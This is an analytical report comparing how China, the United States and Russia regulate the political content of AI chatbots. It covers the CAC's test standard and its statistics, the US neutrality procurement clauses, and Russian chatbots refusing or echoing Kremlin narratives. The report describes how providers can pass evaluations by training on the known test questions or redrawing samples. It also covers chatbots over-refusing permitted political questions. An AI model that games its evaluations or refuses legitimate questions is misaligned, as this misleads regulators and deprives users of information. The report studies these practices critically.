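The exam is easier to pass because providers can prepare models for the specific questions and because those questions are simple. The standard suggests that providers collect questions that provoke risky answers, use them to improve the model and then test it again, but nothing requires them to keep fresh questions for the final test. A model can therefore do well because it was trained on the same questions. Bit Wise noted that the draft required no attempt to trick the model, for example by asking about Tiananmen under the pretext of studying foreign misinformation.

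The 90% mark also applies to the model's output before filtering. A model could give unacceptable answers to one test question in ten and still pass, leaving the provider to catch such answers by other means. Ablove and colleagues argue that training alone is too unreliable to meet China's legal requirements, which would explain the separate filters they found.

### What 900 out of 1,000 can and cannot show

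Suppose the reviewers in Hangzhou pass 900 of 1,000 sampled answers. The model has met the requirement, but another random sample would probably give a slightly different score. The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion that passed and n is the number of answers. In this case it is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the model's true pass rate on questions of this kind is probably between 88.1% and 91.9%. If the company's question bank has only 2,000 questions, the sample covers half of it, and the range for the bank narrows to about 88.7% to 91.3%.

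A model slightly below the required level therefore has a reasonable chance of passing. With a large question bank, a model whose true rate is 89% would score 900 or more about one time in six. The standard doesn't limit how often a provider can repeat the draw, and in five independent attempts this model would have about a 60% chance of passing at least once.

The overall score also doesn't show which topics a model failed on, so two models with the same score could treat dissent very differently. If the bank contains only the minimum number of questions on the values group, 400 out of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 200 of them. A model that scores 90% could have failed 100 of those 200, or it could have made no political mistakes and failed 100 questions on copyright and privacy.

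None of these calculations applies to the questions people actually ask. A confidence interval describes the sampled question bank, and the company chose the questions in that bank.

The definition of a pass is a bigger problem than sampling error. An answer passes if it contains none of the 31 risks, and leaving out one side of a dispute is not among them. For example, a user might ask why some people in Taiwan support independence. One answer might say only that Taiwan has always been part of China and that a few separatists are misleading the public. Another might explain the island's separate government since 1949, its democratic elections and its residents' sense of identity, and then give Beijing's objections. A cautious reviewer might fail the second answer for undermining national unity, but the first would almost certainly pass, and a model that always gave such one-sided answers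 could score 100%.

Under the standard, providers should improve accuracy, but it defines accuracy partly as agreement with "mainstream perception", and the assessor checks only that the provider has technical measures for it. The standard contains no test for one-sidedness, which would require listing the main positions on a question and counting how many of them an answer mentions.

### The duty to refuse and the duty to answer

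The standard requires a chatbot to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal or unhealthy content, and to answer all others. It should be willing to discuss 13 topics, including China's political system, beliefs, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", the official term for people who died for the nation or the revolution. In principle, these rules prevent a chatbot from avoiding politics altogether.

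The standard may encourage chatbots to reframe political questions rather than refuse them. A chatbot has to answer questions about the political system without harming the national image, and the easiest way to do both is to give the official account. Few of R1's censored replies are outright refusals, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove that the tests are the cause. The standard also doesn't define a refusal, so a company might count a deflection as an answer.

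The 5% limit still allows a model to refuse political questions. If the company includes the minimum of 20 history questions in a bank of 500, a sample of 300 will contain about 12. A model that refused all 12 and answered everything else would have a refusal rate of 4% and would pass. The company can also choose easy history questions, such as when the Tang dynasty began, and put anything about 1989 in the bank of questions to refuse. *China's AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Chinese models refuse political questions more often than foreign ones, which is compatible with the 5% limit.

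Specialised chatbots are allowed to refuse more questions. The maker of a cooking assistant can leave history out of the questions the assistant should answer, as long as it adds history to the questions the assistant should refuse. A user who asks such an assistant about the famine of 1959 to 1961 might get a refusal, which counts as good design under the standard.

### Filing and the regulator's tests

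Once the chatbot passes the company's own tests, the CAC tests it separately. Bit Wise reconstructed this process in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. A company usually begins by registering its algorithm, a procedure that dates from 2022 and is largely a formality. A public chatbot must then complete a more demanding filing. The company submits its safety assessment, user agreement, annotation rules, keyword list and test questions, and gives the CAC's provincial branch accounts to question the model before launch. If officials are dissatisfied, the company retrains the model and tries again, sometimes repeatedly.

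One lawyer said that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust its model and resubmit, but that some may stay stuck in this cycle for a long time. Experts disagree about whether to call the process registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, wrote that many companies now only have to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan, since a regulator that can test a product and delay its launch has the main powers of a licensing authority.

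The CAC's tests appear to focus on politics. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a July 2024 Financial Times report that the CAC had made ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI take part in a review. According to people involved, officials asked each model batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and Xi Jinping. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC uses outside agencies for such tests, but they did not identify any. They also disagreed on whether provincial offices test models themselves or just pass the documents to Beijing.

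Several reports suggest that officials ask for more than the standard does. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a Wall Street Journal article, also from July 2024, that put the required number of test questions at 20,000 to 70,000, 10 to 35 times the standard's minimum. The article said companies also had to supply 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. NetEase, a Chinese technology company, gave Bit Wise a lower figure. It recommended preparing 5,000 to 10,000 test questions and showing a refusal rate of at least 97%, because provincial offices often want higher scores than the standard requires.

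NetEase sells compliance services, so it gains if customers expect officials to be strict, and the newspaper's sources were anonymous. By December 2025, the Journal was describing a test of 2,000 questions, the standard's minimum. The much larger figures may reflect what particular offices did early on. Still, the reports agree that meeting the written minimum may not be enough.

A higher required refusal rate could also affect harmless questions. To move from 95% to 97%, a company has to eliminate two-fifths of the cases in which its model answers a question it should have refused. The simplest way is to make the model or its filters more sensitive, which will usually lead it to refuse more acceptable questions too.

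### How many services have filed

The number of filings has grown quickly. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had counted 64 generative AI services by December 2023 and 302 a year later (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025). The total was 748 at the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). The latest count is 1,245 by 31 October 2026 (CAC, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). The CAC accepted 133 of these in September and October, compared with 48 in January and February (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026).

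Another 955 applications had completed a separate registration with local offices. This procedure is for products that directly call a model that has already completed a filing, such as a travel app that uses Alibaba's Qwen to answer its customers. One company's decisions about political content can therefore reach people through many brands. Every application must display the name of the model and its filing or registration number. Users can identify the model from this notice, but it doesn't include the regulator's test questions or the model's score.

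These totals don't measure how difficult approval is, because the CAC publishes only successful applications. In May 2024, the Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated that about 45% of the country's 305 models had completed registration. Bit Wise warned against reading this as a pass rate, since academic institutions had built 60 of the models and may never have intended to release them.

### Monitoring after launch

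Once the chatbot is public, the company must screen what users type and employ enough monitoring staff for the size of its service. These staff must also follow changes in national policy. The company's keyword list is due for an update at least weekly, so it can start blocking mentions of a new scandal within days, without retraining its model.

The company must also announce a rule for suspending people who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy content. The TC260 document set the limit at three such entries in a row or five in a day, while the 2025 standard lets each company set its own. A curious user who rephrases a blocked question several times could therefore lose access to the whole service, which further discourages such questions.

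These controls can apply even when a model runs on a phone. The standard requires such products to check answers against a keyword list stored on the device, update the list when the phone is online, and keep safety logs that the user can export or the phone can upload.

### Campaigns and penalties

Besides this routine supervision, the CAC runs campaigns called "Clear and Bright", in which it directs local offices and companies to deal with particular online problems within a few months. Its 2025 campaign against AI misuse removed 960,000 pieces of AI-generated content in three months, according to Woo.

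A larger campaign began in April 2026. Its first targets included models without a filing, weak filters, missing labels on AI-generated content, and "data poisoning", or planting misleading material for models to learn from. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that authorities dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, removed over 6 million pieces of content, and took down nine open-source datasets. Only 988 services had filed and 598 applications had registered by the end of June, according to TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Some of the 14,000 may have had a filing and broken another rule, but the gap suggests that many small products reach the public without filing.

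Xinhua's figures combine political content with fraud, pornography and unlabelled pictures, so they can't show how much dissent the campaign removed. Nor can they show that violations have increased since 2025, because the two drives had different targets. They are better evidence of what regulators want companies to do. Huawei's app store began checking whether AI products had completed a filing, and Alibaba improved its keyword blocking. Zhipu built a system that cross-checks conversations in which a user's apparent intention reverses over several messages, a tactic that the standard's single-question tests would miss.

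Penalties are harder to trace. The two services that Ablove and colleagues say were shut down in July 2023 were obscure sites, Lingxiang Zhiwen AI and Chongqing Sentinel Expansion Fans. The Interim Measures had not yet taken effect, so the orders presumably relied on older law. In the 2026 campaign, Beijing's office removed a number of apps and accounts, and Guangdong's office summoned companies for official warnings. But Xinhua names no company that was penalized, and mentions the large providers only as examples of good conduct. These accounts contain no case of a major provider paying a fine for a political answer. Penalties may be rare, officials may settle such matters in private, or companies may restrict their chatbots enough to avoid penalties.

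### What compliance costs

Much of the cost of compliance is labour. Yu reported in *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* that DeepSeek had formed a group of twenty people to write safety tests, including rewordings of the same question. Politics was only part of their work, so the value requirement accounts for only part of this expense. Smaller companies can buy help. Woo reported in *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test* that specialised agencies now prepare companies for the exam. In 2024, by contrast, industry insiders said that almost every developer ran its own tests.

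Compliance also causes delays. Bit Wise suggested that some companies might launch abroad while they waited for approval, or sell to businesses because products for the public face stricter requirements. A small company can avoid much of the work by building on a model that has already completed a filing, and the 224 new registrations in September and October 2026 suggest that this route is popular. As a result, fewer companies probably decide for themselves how a chatbot discusses politics.

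People familiar with official thinking told Woo that the authorities worry these burdens could stifle innovation. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to simplify filing and reduce its cost. Competition may also weaken enforcement. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the Standardization Administration of China text, says it is "unclear how enforceable" the stricter requirements are when Chinese companies release new models so quickly.

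A company could cut its compliance costs by blocking more subjects entirely, because that is cheaper than carefully reviewing individual answers. Lower compliance costs would therefore not necessarily expose users to more dissenting views.

### What outsiders cannot see

The CAC doesn't publish its questions, its pass marks or the changes it demands. Providers submit their keyword lists, annotation rules and test questions to the regulator, but the standard doesn't require them to publish any of these. When a chatbot refuses a question, outsiders therefore can't tell whether an official objected to an earlier answer, the company guessed that one would, or a general safety filter reacted to a word.

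Downloading a model's weights solves only part of this problem. American researchers told Woo that much of the censorship disappeared when they ran Chinese models on their own computers, whereas Naseh and colleagues found that R1's political behaviour persisted in private copies. Both could be right, since companies train their models differently and rely on filters to different degrees. The published weights may also differ from the version that the regulator tested. To measure what the CAC's review changes, researchers would need the same model from before and after its filing, and a record of the changes officials requested.

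## United States: ideological neutrality as a condition of federal purchase

A company can launch a chatbot for the American public without completing anything like China's filing. The federal rule on political values covers only what federal agencies buy. It comes from Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. Trump writes in the order that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market but has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda.

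### The two principles

The order requires agencies to buy only language models built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI".

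Diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) is the only dogma the order names. The order defines the term in its opening statement of purpose, not in the principle itself. Part of the definition concerns accuracy, such as distorting facts about race or sex, and one of the examples is an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. Another part covers the "incorporation of concepts like" critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. Scholars argue about these ideas, and many Americans accept them. They are also dissenting views, because the present administration disputes them, so a rule that discourages a model from using them is not neutral in the ordinary meaning of the word.

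Two qualifications narrow the rule. Developers must not "intentionally" encode partisan or ideological judgments, so an unintended slant from the training text may not count. The ban also exempts judgments that the user prompts or can readily see. A model may therefore give a one-sided answer to a speechwriter who asks for the best case for affirmative action. It is less clear what "readily see" covers, but the order also lets a seller satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. If such disclosure is enough, a company could sell the government a model with a political slant as long as the buyer could see the slant.

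### What the memorandum asks of sellers

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal spending and management. Its director issued them on 11 December 2025 in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum repeats both principles almost word for word but drops "such as DEI".

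The neutrality requirement applies to any language model an agency buys, however the agency plans to use it. National security systems are exempt, though agencies are encouraged to apply the principles there too. The requirement also exempts models under free open-source licences, which agencies should still check before use, and AI that a contractor uses for its own administration.

Every seller has to supply four things:

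- an acceptable use policy, which separates proper from improper uses of the product;
- a model, system or data card, meaning a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model and what risks it found;
- resources for users, such as tutorials;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, for which an ordinary inbox is enough.

Most large developers already publish the first three, so meeting the minimum takes them little extra work. An agency that wants more assurance, for instance because the public will use the chatbot, can also request the system prompt, the kinds of output that safety filters restrict, and the results of bias tests. It can ask about any training done abroad and any change the developer made to comply with a government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". That last item would cover changes made to a Chinese model for the Interim Measures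 or to an American model for a state law. Agencies should, where practicable, avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

Vought also recognises in the memorandum that many sellers are resellers or integrators who did not build the model and may know little about it. He adds that neutrality matters less for some products, such as a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, where truthfulness is likely to matter more.

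Agencies must write the principles into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones before extending them. They should make the requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, which allows them to end the contract if a seller refuses to correct a violation. Under the executive order, the seller gets a reasonable period to fix the problem; if the agency then ends the contract, the seller pays to remove the system. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give their own staff a way to report biased answers. The General Services Administration, which runs many of the government's shared contracts, signed a revised internal AI directive that day (GSA, 2026). The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise, but the executive order has no expiry date.

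Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* describes the guidance memorandum as "relatively limited" because it does not ban any particular model and instead requires sellers to explain how they built, trained and modified theirs. That is accurate for the memorandum, but agencies set their own contract terms, and some have gone further.

### From guidance to contracts

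In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) introduced a contract clause under which a chatbot's default answers may not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The clause covers what the chatbot says, whereas the executive order mostly covers what its developer intended. The contractor has to test for bias, including with pairs of matched prompts where feasible, and verify compliance again every year. If the department finds a material violation, it sends a written notice with a deadline for fixing it. A contractor that misses the deadline can lose payment, have functions suspended, receive a bad performance record or lose the contract. The clause does not yet cover the companies that run the department's national laboratories.

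GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), again named DEI and gave the government the right to test a model with its own benchmarks without having to show them to the company. The second draft, in June, no longer named DEI but listed more ways a contractor could break the rule. As the law firm Venable (2026) quotes it, the draft barred contractors from embedding ideological judgments through "training data selection, fine-tuning", system prompts or other methods.

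Companies objected to the rule's wording and to how it assigned blame. GSA received more than 75 comments, and the data company Palantir asked it to withdraw the rule, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), a contractors' group, said that a firm that only installs another company's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

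GSA issued the clause in late September 2026, effective 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause dropped most of the neutrality wording. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity when users seek facts or analysis.

| Text | What it requires on neutrality | Names DEI? |
|---|---|---|
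| White House order, July 2025 | No manipulation in favour of dogmas; no intentional partisan judgments | Yes |
| Vought memorandum, December 2025 | The same | No |
| GSA first draft, March 2026 | The same, through "commercial efforts" | Yes |
| Department of Energy clause, May 2026 | Default answers favour no party, ideology or viewpoint | No |
| GSA second draft, June 2026, quoted by Venable | No partisan judgments through training data, fine-tuning or system prompts | No |
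| GSA issued clause, September 2026, quoted by Will | No separate duty; "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity | No |

Under the revised clause, the government can still run automated assessments for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend a model at any time. It can also still ask for documents about compliance with the "unbiased AI principles", although the clause no longer lists them. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman says in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that the changes "reflect how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, worries that "ideological content" could come to mean whatever an official dislikes.

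The clause is also provisional. The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a policy that takes effect before formal rulemaking. For now, a company that sells the same model through GSA and to the Energy Department has to meet two quite different standards derived from the same order.

### Why neutrality is hard to test

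Suppose an analyst at the Justice Department asks a chatbot, "Why do Black Americans go to prison more often than white Americans?" The truth-seeking principle applies because the question is factual. The analyst hasn't asked for any particular perspective, so the answer doesn't fall under the exception for prompted judgments.

One answer might mention only poverty and differences in arrests for violent crime. A second might add discrimination by police and courts. It could cite the US Sentencing Commission, which reported in 2023 that Black men received federal sentences 13.4% longer than white men after it adjusted for the other factors in its data. A third might attribute the whole racial gap to systemic racism.

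The third answer claims more than the evidence supports, but the choice between the first two is harder. A reviewer could mark down the second under the order's definition of DEI for incorporating the concept of systemic racism, or mark down the first under truth-seeking for leaving out relevant evidence. A careful answer would say that the unexplained sentencing gap might come from discrimination or from something the commission couldn't measure. Even that answer puts the view that the courts treat everyone alike at a disadvantage, so the Energy Department's clause, taken literally, may forbid every informative reply.

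Matched prompts avoid some of this difficulty. A tester asks the model to argue that racism in the courts explains the gap, then to argue the opposite, and compares the replies. If one is a fluent essay and the other is a short paragraph full of warnings, the tester can see that the model treats the two sides differently without knowing which is right. But equal treatment is appropriate only when the evidence is fairly balanced. A model that argued with equal confidence that the 2020 presidential election was stolen and that it was not would do well on this test despite being poor at truth-seeking. Both prompts also request a perspective, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would have answered the analyst's plain question.

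AI companies have built their own tests of political neutrality. In October 2025 OpenAI described a set of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from neutral to politically charged. It graded the answers for five faults, such as expressing a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of opposing requests. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Both companies used a language model as the grader, which makes a large test practical, but a grader may fail to detect a political lean that it shares with the model it is grading. The companies also chose the topics. Small differences between scores in the nineties therefore mean little, though a gap of about 30 points probably reflects a real difference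 in even-handedness.

Neither M-26-04 nor the Energy Department's clause specifies how large a difference between matched answers counts as bias. The trade group ACT (2026) complained that GSA did not have to disclose its evaluation methods and that this left companies open to arbitrary termination. GSA has a reason to keep its test questions secret, because developers can train a model to pass questions they have seen, as Chinese providers are free to do. But it could answer much of ACT's complaint by publishing its scoring rules and a pass mark without the questions.

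### Buying power and the First Amendment

The argument for the order is that the government, as a customer, can choose what it buys. An agency that buys an encyclopedia for its staff can pick the one it thinks most accurate, and taxpayers of any party may reasonably not want a benefits chatbot to lecture them. When an agency's chatbot answers a citizen, the government is arguably speaking for itself, and the First Amendment doesn't require it to be neutral about its own message. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed the government to fund family-planning projects on condition that they did not promote abortion. A company that sells a chatbot to the government can still sell a different one to everyone else.

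Critics reply that a company may prefer to sell everyone the same model, because training a separate one for a single customer is expensive. The order refers to how developers build a model, and GSA's June draft expressly named training data and fine-tuning, so both apply to the parts of a product that the government and public versions are most likely to share. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that wrote to GSA with the EFF and two other organisations, warned that undefined standards could pressure developers to change their models to suit an administration's political aims.

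The pressure on a company depends on what it stands to lose, and a 2026 dispute showed that this can be more than one contract. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic refused because it feared their use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. GSA then removed the company from its contract programmes, according to JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*. The dispute was not about political neutrality, and Anthropic did not give in, but it shows how much leverage the government has. GSA's retreat on the neutrality wording suggests that suppliers have some leverage too.

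The dispute also produced two First Amendment rulings. In August, as Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reports, District Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the government's views on AI. She wrote that officials wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance". In September a federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's First Amendment claim in a separate case about a different rule. According to the majority opinion, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), a company has to prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took materially adverse action, and that the speech caused the action. The two judges in the majority accepted the first two points but not the third. They wrote that the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a share of a $200 million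 contract even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI for years, and had turned against it only when negotiations over the term broke down. The third judge did not decide the constitutional question because she thought that no statute authorised the Pentagon's action.

The judges disagreed more about why the Pentagon acted than about the law. On either approach, an agency could not drop a supplier because its chief executive had criticised the president. The appeals court's reasoning would help an agency that dropped a supplier for rejecting a neutrality clause, although such a clause concerns what a model says, whereas the Pentagon's term concerned what the military could do with it. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, notes that Lin did not even decide whether a company's choices about how its technology is used are protected speech.

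An older case, *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), may be a better guide. The Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring groups that received federal money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. It held that the government could decide what its money paid for, but could not use that money to control what recipients said outside the funded programme. By analogy, a neutrality clause is legally safest when it covers only the version of a model that an agency buys, and most open to challenge when a company can comply only by changing the model it offers to everyone.

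A company that changes its public product only to please a large customer would have a weaker First Amendment claim, since nobody has forced it. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into suppressing speech. A law that imposed neutrality on all chatbots would be much more vulnerable than a condition on federal purchases. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as its maker's speech.

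### State demands and federal objections

Some state officials have tried to influence public chatbots directly. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about chatbots that had reportedly placed Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested such answers might be deceptive under the state's consumer protection law and demanded records about how the companies trained and moderated their models.

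Bailey treated the ranking as a factual error and cited Trump's support for Israel as proof. But such a ranking depends on how one weighs policies against rhetoric, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about the order. If a company can face an investigation over such an answer, its safest response is to refuse to rank presidents at all. The same incentive leads Chinese providers to over-block. Bailey's letters did not require anything, and a court would have had to impose any penalty. However, they concerned products available to the public, which the federal order does not cover.

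The federal government has accused states of distorting chatbots' answers. On the day Vought issued his memorandum, Trump signed a second order that told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". In July 2026 the FTC warned in a proposed policy statement that companies risk deceiving consumers and facing federal enforcement if they "alter or steer" outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*.

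The theory is that consumers expect a model's honest best answer, so a company that secretly adjusts it misleads them. This is plausible where a company promises accuracy and then hides a change that makes answers false. But Colorado's law is a weak example because it concerned "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring and lending, not what chatbots say about politics. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the state had already repealed it.

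Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". The Techdirt opinion piece *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the proposal to the FTC's failed attempt in 1978 to limit advertisements for sugary foods on children's television. The First Amendment lets the government punish false commercial claims, so the FTC could act against a company that lied about how its chatbot works. But the FTC would have to settle questions like the one about prisons to decide which answers about race or sex are "truthful".

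### Whether public chatbots have changed

The political behaviour of public chatbots has changed, but the timing makes it hard to credit Trump's order. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people in February 2024, 17 months before he signed the order, because users mocked images much like the ones it later described. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than their predecessors. It released GPT-5 in August 2025, two weeks after the order, so most of the training must have been complete before he signed it.

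Companies may also have anticipated the rule, since Trump's allies had complained about "woke AI" long before he took office again. To separate that motive from ordinary commercial ones, researchers would need to ask the public and government versions of a model the same questions before and after a contract took effect. If the government version alone changed, the order would have affected only federal staff and people who use an agency's chatbot.

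## Rules in Russia, Vietnam, India, Turkey and the European Union compared

Russia, like the United States, makes its value requirement a condition of public money, although the Russian government can also make approved models compulsory in particular fields. Vietnam and Turkey rely mainly on older bans on political content. India told companies to get permission before releasing unreliable models but soon withdrew the demand. The EU makes large companies study and reduce certain risks, but it doesn't require chatbots to express a particular view.

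### Russia's traditional values

President Putin signed Russia's first AI law, No. 243-FZ, on 26 July 2026. It covers general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters, and one of its principles is "consideration and respect for traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Business groups criticised the first version of the bill, but this clause remained, according to Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026).

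The clause matters most to companies that want the state to recognise their model as "sovereign" or "national". *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) explains that a sovereign model consists entirely of Russian-made components, while a national one may include foreign components under an open licence. Both need a Russian developer, Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and a finding that the model complies with Russian law and traditional values. An industry source quoted by Meduza expected Sberbank's model to qualify as sovereign and Yandex's as national.

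BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026) reports that the check is voluntary and that passing it makes a model eligible for state support and public procurement. A company can therefore offer the public a chatbot that has never passed, and foreign models remain legal. So far the check is closer to the American purchasing condition than to China's filing requirement. But from 1 March 2027 the government can name cases in which only sovereign or national models are allowed. The official explanatory note mentions state information systems, and Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the eventual list may be longer. Models already in use in a restricted field on that date can stay until September 2032 if their data remains in Russia. The law provides for liability, but the authorities have not yet set specific penalties, according to the Association of European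 Businesses' *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026).

An earlier draft went further and would have required developers to fine-tune sovereign models to reinforce traditional values. T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt* quotes the draft's list of these values, which matches the list in a 2022 presidential decree. It includes patriotism, "service to the Fatherland", a strong family, mercy, justice, and human rights and freedoms. Like China's twelve values, these can conflict. Mercy and human rights are reasons to describe civilian deaths in Ukraine frankly, but an official could cite service to the Fatherland as a reason to leave them out. Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that in June the drafters also dropped a category of "trusted" models for government and critical infrastructure.

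On 30 November 2026, Russia's digital ministry published draft rules for testing AI models, which it plans to bring into effect on 1 March 2027. According to TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей* (2026), the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, would run the tests at the state's expense. A developer would disclose its model's architecture and size, confirm that its servers are in Russia, and give the institute unlimited access to the model through an API. The institute would then give the model test tasks and compare its answers with reference data, partly by using other AI models as graders.

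The tests in Russia's draft differ from the Chinese tests in two ways that matter for political speech. An answer passes the Chinese tests if it contains none of the listed risks, so a bland reply is safe. If Russia's reference data consists of approved answers, a model might have to reproduce the state's position to score well. The draft also provides for the test tasks to be published, and updated no more than once a year. Outsiders could then put the same questions to the same models, which they can't do with the CAC's questions, but developers could also train their models on the published tasks.

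The industry has helped to shape the test. CNews' *«Яндекс» создает тест для проверки ИИ* (2026) reports that in August Yandex presented the Russian government with a concept for a national dataset for checking AI against the values. A company that proposes the test may find it easier to pass, although it also has a reason to keep the questions clear and predictable.

Officials describe the rule as broader than it is. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said that AI models must fully correspond to traditional values, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), but the law requires this only of models seeking the two statuses. Putin argues that a model trained on "foreign values" quietly passes them on to its users, so Russia must control how its own models behave. China makes the same sovereignty argument, with the same weakness.

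### What Russian chatbots did before the law

Russian chatbots avoided politics well before 2026. In May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, who heads the presidential human rights council, complained that Yandex's and VKontakte's assistants would not discuss the status of Donetsk and Luhansk or the killing of civilians in Bucha, while ChatGPT gave both sides. The Moscow Times' *Russian chatbots slammed for dodging Ukraine war questions* (2024) reports that Yandex's head of AI development hinted that the reason was the risk of criminal prosecution for a "wrong" answer. Since March 2022, Russia's criminal code has punished "false information" about the armed forces with up to 15 years in prison.

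The refusals are also most common where a domestic audience would encounter them. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures. Sberbank's GigaChat and YandexGPT had very high refusal rates in Russian, and both refused most often about people born in Russia. Many of the refusals were stock texts, which suggests a separate filter. For example, YandexGPT deflected a Russian-language question about Hunter Biden by saying that many websites had information on the topic and linking to Yandex's search page.

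Yandex's assistant Alice refuses some questions about the war in Ukraine and endorses the Kremlin's account in answer to others. *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) describes a test of six models with seven questions based on Russian propaganda narratives. Alice refused the English questions, according to Euronews (2026). Respublica reports that in Russian it endorsed the Kremlin's account in six of seven answers, including the claim that the Bucha massacre was staged. Two evaluators scored all 126 answers, but Alice's Russian score rests on only seven questions, all about subjects already known to attract propaganda. The score is good evidence that Alice reframes some facts about the war, but it can't reliably show how often Alice reframes politics in general.

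Some filters block even content that follows the official line. *Generic visuality of war?* (2025) sent prompts about Russia's war in Ukraine to Kandinsky, a Russian image generator, and Midjourney, an American one. Kandinsky blocked 49% of them and Midjourney blocked none. The blocked prompts included some that described Russia's capture of Ukrainian cities as "liberation", the Kremlin's term. A developer that wanted to promote the state's values would presumably have allowed those pictures, so the filter seems more like an attempt to avoid the subject.

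All this behaviour predates the law, so the law cannot have caused it. Fear of prosecution is a more likely explanation, although ordinary commercial caution and the mix of Russian-language training text may contribute. The new tests could reduce refusals if the institute marks chatbots down for them, but the chatbots would probably give the state's account instead.

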